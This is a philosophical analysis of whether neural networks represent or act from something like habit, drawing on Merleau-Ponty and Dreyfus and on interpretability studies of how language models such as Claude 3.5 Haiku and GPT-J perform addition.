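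Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, both 0.5, and the score for "banana" is 2a − b, which is 0.5. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises a to 0.7 and lowers b to 0.4, which doubles the score to 1.0. After many such steps on a real network, banana-like shapes appear, although the network stores no picture of a banana. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that people similarly "imagine *redly*" by reactivating the process by which they see red, rather than by looking up the colour.

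This comparison is the most fruitful, because it shows concretely how a system could produce an image without storing a copy. It also amounts to a hypothesis that imagining and perceiving share a mechanism in people. But testing it would probably require brain measurements, which the method sets aside.

Another parallel is less convincing. Sartre observed that someone can picture the Panthéon without being able to count its columns, and can picture a friend from the front and in profile at once. Beckmann and colleagues find the same vagueness and mixed viewpoints in generated images. But every pixel of a generated image has a definite value, so anyone can count the columns it shows, even if there are seven and part of an eighth. Sartre's mental image has no definite number of columns, which is different from having the wrong number.

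Other philosophers have drawn the opposite lesson from similar material. Shane Denson proposed a Sartrean account of how language models combine their material into a unity. Fazi's *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* responds with a Kantian account, in which the unity belongs to a structure rather than a self, and representation is central. Both start from established descriptions of the mind but disagree about whether the model represents anything.

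In their account of language, Beckmann and colleagues treat a concept as another habit. It lets people recognise and imagine things, as the concept "red" does, and it also supports inferences. Someone who has never seen a platypus, even in a picture, may still know that it is a mammal. Image classifiers can model the first role, and networks that fill in missing words can model the second. They also mention a network trained to match images with captions, which learned to divide images into meaningful regions without being taught to. They compare this with patients who had lost the names of colours and could no longer sort objects by colour. Merleau-Ponty took these cases to show that words help to organise perception.

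They draw a new definition of representation from these cases. A conscious representation, which they spell "re-presentation", is an act in which past experience becomes active again, and it cannot be separated from the process that produces it. They allow that activity in a region of a network may count as a re-presentation if the region plays a specific role.

That allowance brings them close to the view they oppose. Suppose a region becomes active when the input is red, later layers use its activity, and activating it artificially makes the network treat a green apple as red. The region then meets Harding's three criteria for representing red. The new definition excludes stored symbols that the network retrieves, but not representation in the weak sense that the Othello-GPT experiments support.

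### What the comparison explains

The general similarity between training and habit extends to almost anything fitted to data. A straight line fitted to the heights and weights of a hundred people depends on every person's measurements without recording any of them individually. The similarity is so general that it cannot explain why one network succeeds where another fails, or distinguish between two networks that solve a task by different methods. McCloskey's complaint about connectionism also applies here.

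Beckmann and colleagues hope for more from the specific comparisons. They suggest, for example, that RotNet could prompt phenomenologists to investigate whether people, too, rely on faces to judge which way is up. An experiment could test this, because if faces are important anchors, a tilted room should come to look upright sooner when there are people in it. A positive result would be a discovery about perception, prompted partly by the network. But it would not favour the phenomenological reading of RotNet, because a cognitivist who thinks that both people and networks represent faces would expect the same result.

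Their suggestions for engineers are vaguer. One is to generate images from the weights of recognition networks, which DeepDream had already done in 2015. They also hope phenomenology might inspire an alternative to backpropagation, or networks whose processing unfolds in time as human habits do, but they describe no design for either.

The comparison also relies on habits and networks both being opaque. People cannot observe the workings of their own habits, so Beckmann and colleagues find it unsurprising that networks are hard to analyse. But the two cases differ, because an engineer can see every number in a network and cannot summarise them, while a driver has no access to the process by which she judges a bend. People's inability to observe their own habits also does not count against the view that the mind uses symbols. Native speakers usually cannot state the rules of their grammar,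 and cognitivists take this as a reason to think the rules are unconscious.

### If networks can be taken apart

In 2023 Beckmann and colleagues wrote that a breakdown of networks into operations on symbols "seems nowhere near". They called networks "non-decomposable", a term they defined using work by Timo Freiesleben and colleagues. A model is *elementwise representational* if every one of its variables, relations and parameters represents something in the phenomenon it models. Networks are non-decomposable because they don't meet this condition.

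A network fails this test if even one weight stands for nothing, so it could contain an accurate map of a game board and still count as non-decomposable. Later discoveries of representations therefore don't refute the claim that networks are non-decomposable. But the claim is also a weak objection to cognitivism, which needs some states to work as symbols and doesn't need every connection in a brain or network to stand for something.

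There is more evidence against the looser claim that nobody can describe a network's processing as operations on symbols. Yang and colleagues found attention heads that handle abstract variables, and McCoy and colleagues replaced a network's encoder with an equation about letters and positions, with little effect on the network's output. Although neither result covers a whole large model, both weaken the claim that there are few technical or empirical reasons to favour a cognitivist reading.

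The vocabulary of habit could still apply after much more progress of this kind, because a habit can have parts. Merleau-Ponty studied patients with brain injuries who had lost particular abilities, and Beckmann and colleagues compare this to disabling part of a network. They accept that researchers have found neurons tied to specific concepts, but answer that these neurons may also have other roles. That reply would be weaker if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main role.

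But they can't treat decomposition as irrelevant, because they say that the seeming non-decomposability of networks supports their thesis that cognitive processes do not break down into symbols. Successful decomposition must therefore count against the thesis, at least for the networks in question. That would leave them with a way of talking about trained networks that is compatible with whatever researchers find inside them.

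### Habits without a body

For Merleau-Ponty, the body that acquires habits is the body as one lives it, not the object a doctor examines. It reaches, turns and looks for the best distance for seeing a picture. Dreyfus concluded that a learner needs a body to learn what people learn. Any two things are alike in some respects, so a network that has learned from examples may group new cases in ways no human would. Dreyfus thought three things limit how people group things: the structure of their brains, the order and frequency with which their moving bodies encounter things, and what they find satisfying. A network without a body would probably miss the similarities that matter to us, and would look "hopelessly stupid".

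Pomerleau's steering network, which followed the grass instead of the road, is the sort of failure Dreyfus had in mind. Language models fit his prediction less well. They have no bodies, yet Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, grouping these inputs as a person would. Dreyfus could answer that such models learned from text and pictures made by people with bodies, who had already sorted the world in human ways. This is plausible, but he would then be conceding that a system without a body can learn many human ways of grouping things second-hand.

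Training also differs from what Merleau-Ponty meant by getting a better grip. Dreyfus uses the children's game in which one player searches for an object and another, who knows where it is, calls "hot" or "cold". A tennis player has no such caller, yet senses that a swing is getting closer to right without knowing what the perfect swing would be. To explain this, Dreyfus turned to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. In Freeman's theory, past experience shapes a landscape of possible brain states, and activity moves towards a low point without any information about where that point is, much as a river flows downhill.

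Gradient descent also moves downhill, but in ordinary supervised training it is guided by labels that contain the right answers. A typical network stops adjusting once training ends, while the blind man keeps refining his use of the cane for as long as he uses it.

Beckmann and colleagues recognise several of these limits. Their preprint, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito's *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023), notes that DeepFace does not move between the eyes and mouth in any order, as a person's gaze does, and that the sequence of a network's operations is not time as a person experiences it. The published article is more cautious in other ways, including in its title. It presents only the outlines of a research programme and speaks by analogy of an "artificial" grip that training produces. It adds that language belongs to a world people share, for which networks have no equivalent. Beckmann and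 colleagues take no position on whether networks are conscious, and say that similar structures in experience and a network would not show that the network experiences anything. They also allow engineers to choose between frameworks, using theirs for learning to drive or play chess, and one based on representations for perceiving a wavelength of light.

Sedimentation is the main idea from Merleau-Ponty that applies to neural networks. His concepts of grip, movement and the lived world lose most of their content without a body.

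### Beckmann's later view

Two years later, Pierre Beckmann took a very different position in a paper on language models written with another philosopher, Matthieu Queloz. They argue that models form features, which they describe as internal representations that work much like human concepts. The 2023 article had raised the suspicion that such patterns represent things only for the scientist who interprets them. Beckmann and Queloz answer a similar doubt about the Golden Gate Bridge feature by citing an experiment at Anthropic. When researchers there forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the system itself uses the feature.

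They treat Othello-GPT the same way. A sceptic might compare its board to a jet stream in a climate model, which an expert can find in the results although no variable in the program stands for it. Beckmann and Queloz reply with the linear probes and interventions from the earlier studies, and add that the board's layout inside the network resembles the real one. In their own analysis, they reduced the directions that the probes had found for the 64 squares to two dimensions, and neighbouring squares ended up next to each other in a rough grid. They admit that they did not test whether the network uses this arrangement, and that Li and colleagues had found a weaker version of it even with probes trained on random transformations of the moves.

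This is clearly a change of view on whether networks have representations of their own, but it is less of a conversion to cognitivism than it may seem. The features are overlapping directions that can be active to different degrees, as connectionists would expect. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel with little central control. For example, when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model uses one pathway that favours sports in general and another that links his name to basketball. Some mechanisms apply a general principle, while others are shallow shortcuts that can outweigh it.

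There is also some continuity with the earlier article. Beckmann and Queloz say that a feature appears in activations, but that the network possesses it in its weights, which dispose the network to respond to certain inputs. A disposition left by past examples is close to what Merleau-Ponty called a habit.

Köstner and Hipólito did not work on the 2025 paper, which does not discuss the 2023 article, so it does not show that all three authors have abandoned their proposal. Much of the 2025 paper's evidence, including the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, dates from after 2023.

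## One addition mechanism under three readings

Addition is useful for comparing the three frameworks because the right answers are known and researchers have studied in detail how several language models reach them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95

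The researchers did not trace the model's own neurons. They trained a second network to imitate its feedforward layers using 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which has four steps:

1. Run the prompt with the features in place of the feedforward layers. Keep the attention patterns of the original model, and add a correction wherever the features get something wrong, so that the output is exactly the same.
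2. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight between them.
3. Drop the features and links that hardly affect the answer, and group similar features by hand.
4. Change some features in the original model and check that the later features and the answer change as expected.

For 36 + 59, this produced two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" activate a feature for that combination, which activates "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The first path can be imprecise, because any estimate between 90 and 100 would have given the same answer. It also makes carrying unnecessary, because it works from the whole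 numbers rather than their tens digits.

The model needs something like the "6 + 9" feature for much the same reason that a single unit cannot compute exclusive-or. Suppose one feature had to detect every sum of 5, so that it was active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Both pairs of problems contain the same four numbers, so they contribute the same total to the feature. Its input therefore can't exceed the threshold for both problems in the first pair and for neither in the second. The model instead has separate features for cases such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, and these feed into the "ends in 5" feature.

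The interventions mostly confirmed the two paths. When the researchers reversed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path collapsed, the size path stayed largely intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise interpreting such number patterns cautiously.

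The "6 + 9" feature is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 + 9" with "9 + 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before and nothing that corresponded to carrying.

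Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to add because training rewarded right answers, and to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. The reply is therefore a good description of how people say they add.

The evidence for the traced mechanism itself has limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The second network may compute the same results in a different way. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried their interventions at several depths and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes a test easier to pass, though it would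 be hard to get 98 or 1998 by luck.

### Heuristics and dials

Two other studies examined addition in models that anyone can download. Both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and each also used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Their conclusions sound incompatible.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for nearly all of the model's arithmetic performance. The researchers plotted when each neuron was active and could assign 91% of these neurons to simple types. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. For 36 + 59, three such neurons might have the patterns "the sum is odd", "the sum is a multiple of 5" and "the sum is between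 88 and 97". The answers 85, 90 and 93 each fit two of these patterns, and only 95 fits all three.

To test this, the researchers removed the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that type should help with fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had more heuristics than the ones it got right, but those heuristics gave the right answer less support in total. The researchers had expected the model to fail where it had too few heuristics.

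Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found what they consider an algorithm. In their account, a model encodes a number as a point on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. One value rises steadily with the number, and four pairs of values trace circles, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. They say the model adds two numbers by applying the "clock" method, known from small networks, to each circle.

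| Numbers per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

The last dial would be enough if the angles were exact. But 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could change the answer. The faster dials protect against this, since 94 and 95 are on opposite sides of the first dial.

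Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then inserted the activations for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by up to 8.34. Inserting only the nine values of the helix raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with equally many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. These controls matter because a repeating pattern in the way a model encodes numbers is weak evidence by itself, as *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows. *Convergent Evolution* reports such a pattern in every system examined, including a network whose encoding did not let a linear probe read the last digit of a number. It reports one even in how often different numbers occur in ordinary text.

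Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that adds the angles. They also accept that the clock may be one of several methods, particularly in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the answer had less effect.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The first three rows of the table could equally well describe heuristic neurons. A neuron that is active for odd sums responds to the first dial, and one that is active for sums in a certain range responds to the steady value or the slowest dial. The accounts describe the same activity at different scales, either one neuron at a time or all the neurons together.

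*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for this. The researchers found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of the layer, that account for most of its contribution to addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 is active at regular intervals, as a heuristic for multiples of 5 would be. The neurons also fall into groups, one for each dial, and the outputs of a group add up to an arrow that points to the right place on its dial. Removing just the two neurons for odd and even made the model less able to separate the right answer from neighbouring numbers.

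The model uses the same neurons to calculate which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, although counting in a cycle of 12 would have been more direct. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may do this differently.

Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this picture fairly well. Ameisen and colleagues found heuristics like those of Nikankin and colleagues, but connected in stages, so they call them a "graph of heuristics" instead of a bag. They regard their two paths as roughly a high-precision and a low-precision version of the clock. But some of their features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit on any dial. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work on a similar split, in which some parts of a model estimate the size of an answer and others handle its remainders.

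The two sides still disagree about the word "algorithm", and could do so even if both accepted all the measurements. Nikankin and colleagues reserve it for a general procedure, such as the column addition children learn. Kantamneni and Tegmark apply it to a procedure that covers numbers below 100 and, in GPT-J, gets about a fifth of the sums wrong.

### Three descriptions of the circuit

None of the studies of addition describes the circuit in all three frameworks. The descriptions below are this report's own and apply the frameworks to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Defenders of each framework might want to change the details.

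On a cognitivist reading, the model follows an unusual procedure, applying rules to states that represent numbers. The "6 + 9" feature represents that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and its link to "ends in 5" is a rule about all such pairs. The same rule applies whether the model is adding 36 and 59 or a volume number and a year. Another rule turns two rough sizes into a rough sum, and a final one picks the number that satisfies both results.

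A connectionist would say that many features each make some answers more likely and others less likely, and that the model outputs 95 because that answer has the most support overall. No single feature has to be right. "Near 92" and "ends in 5" are convenient names for patterns whose exact effects depend on the weights, and someone who took the names literally would sometimes predict the wrong answer.

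In the phenomenological description, the model has practised on many sums during training and is now disposed to answer 36 + 59 correctly, without having stored those sums or consulting a rule. It is like a person who sees immediately that the answer is in the nineties and ends in 5. When asked how she did it, she recites the method she learned at school, much as an expert in Dreyfus's account of skill might fall back on a beginner's rules.

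Dreyfus's experts began with rules and outgrew them, but at least one model, Pythia-6.9B, did not learn addition that way. Nikankin and colleagues examined it at intervals during training and found that heuristics were already its main method at the earliest stage when it could add reasonably well. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

### What each description predicts

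| Situation | Cognitivist | Connectionist | Phenomenological | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the last-digit path | Right size, but a last digit that follows from a different rule | Right size, with support leaking to nearby answers | Part of the skill is lost | Real between the first two |
| Damage to the size path | Right last digit, wrong size | The same, less cleanly | Part of the skill is lost | Mostly wording |
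| Unfamiliar numbers | Success as far as the rules reach, then failure | Gradual decline | Decline as practice runs out | Real for the first, wording for the other two |
| The model's own account | May or may not match | May or may not match | Should usually not match | Real, but small |

The evidence on damage is mixed. The cognitivist description predicts the answers 98 and 1998, since changing one item in a rule produced the result of another rule, but the 91 is an exception. When the researchers reversed the "6 + 9" features themselves, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, which looks more like leaking support. The 91 is only weak evidence for the connectionist description, which allows for it without predicting it. The phenomenological description is compatible with all of these results. Habits can have parts, but the idea of a habit doesn't imply that this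 one has a part for last digits.

A better test would be to turn the "6 + 9" feature down gradually. If it works as a symbol, the answer should stay at 95 for a while and then switch. If it is one influence among many, the probability of 95 should fall steadily as the probabilities of neighbouring numbers rise.

The school method works for numbers of any length, so a model that had learned it as a general rule should be able to add longer numbers than it had practised. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that small Llama models trained on arithmetic could not do this. Even when a model encoded the last digit of the sum more clearly, its accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits. This counts against a general rule in those models, though the paper notes that longer numbers are harder to encode as well as harder to add. A cognitivist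 can instead say that the model has many narrow rules, but with enough of them this description becomes hard to distinguish from the connectionist one.

The cognitivist description does better when the numbers are familiar and the setting is new, because it explains why the same feature should help with sums, journal volumes and tables of astronomical measurements. The other two descriptions are consistent with this reuse but give less reason to expect it.

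All three readings can explain why the model's account of its method doesn't match the method. Phenomenologists can point out that people can't observe how their habits work, cognitivists don't expect people to be able to state their rules, and connectionists can treat an explanation as one more output learned from text. Phenomenology predicts the mismatch more firmly only if networks share the human inability to look inside a habit. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can learn to describe their own internal workings, and whether they do so better than other models trained for the same task. If they can, a model's access to its own skills may be quite unlike a person's.

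### Rivals or different words

Philosophers say that evidence *underdetermines* theory when it fits more than one theory. Sometimes this is temporary. The cognitivist and connectionist descriptions currently fit the addition circuit about equally well, but experiments such as turning a feature down gradually could distinguish between them. In the harder case, two descriptions predict the same result for every possible observation. The connectionist and phenomenological descriptions nearly do this for the mechanism itself, so they may not be rivals at all.

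In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett argues that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a full list of the data, even if that description has exceptions. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and GPT-J gets 80.5% of them right. One could list all 10,000 of its answers, or write "it gives the sum, except in these 1,950 cases". The second description is much shorter, so on this view addition is a real pattern in what GPT-J does, despite its frequent errors.

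The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people who see different patterns in a series of events and bet on what comes next. Each expects a certain number of errors, and both can get rich. He thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has found the true pattern. In the case of the circuit, the cognitivist would bet on a short list of rules and accept exceptions such as 91, while the connectionist would keep a longer description in the hope of having fewer exceptions. The phenomenologist has the shortest description, but it can't be used to choose which numbers to bet on.

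A realist will object that the circuit is a particular mechanism, so a description of it is either accurate or not. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends a similar view, arguing that a network contains exactly one explanation of itself, which consists of its internal steps. Researchers should therefore try to match those steps layer by layer, not just the output. This standard gives a good reason to reject the model's story about carrying the 1, which gives the right answer for every sum but includes a step that researchers did not find in the model.

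The standard is less help in choosing between the cognitivist and the connectionist, because both point to the same features, in the same layers, with the same effects. A realist could conclude that they have a single explanation in two vocabularies, or insist that one of them is more accurate. If one is more accurate, the difference has to show up somewhere, presumably in the exceptions.

Pluralists think that several descriptions can be equally good and that the choice depends on what one wants to know. The philosopher of science James McAllister has asked how anyone can tell which of the many patterns in data correspond to something in the world, a question that makes pluralism attractive. Someone who wants to change 1995 to 1998 needs the cognitivist's rule about last digits. Someone who wants to know why damage produced 91 will have to examine the weights, and a psychologist comparing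 the model with a fluent adult may find the idea of habit useful. Pluralists still have to reject some descriptions, including the story about carrying.

The pluralist answer seems right about the phenomenological description, which mostly adds a comparison with people and conflicts with the other two only over self-reports. But the other two are less compatible than pluralists claim. Cognitivists and connectionists expect different errors when someone damages the circuit, so the results could show that at least one of them is wrong on that point.
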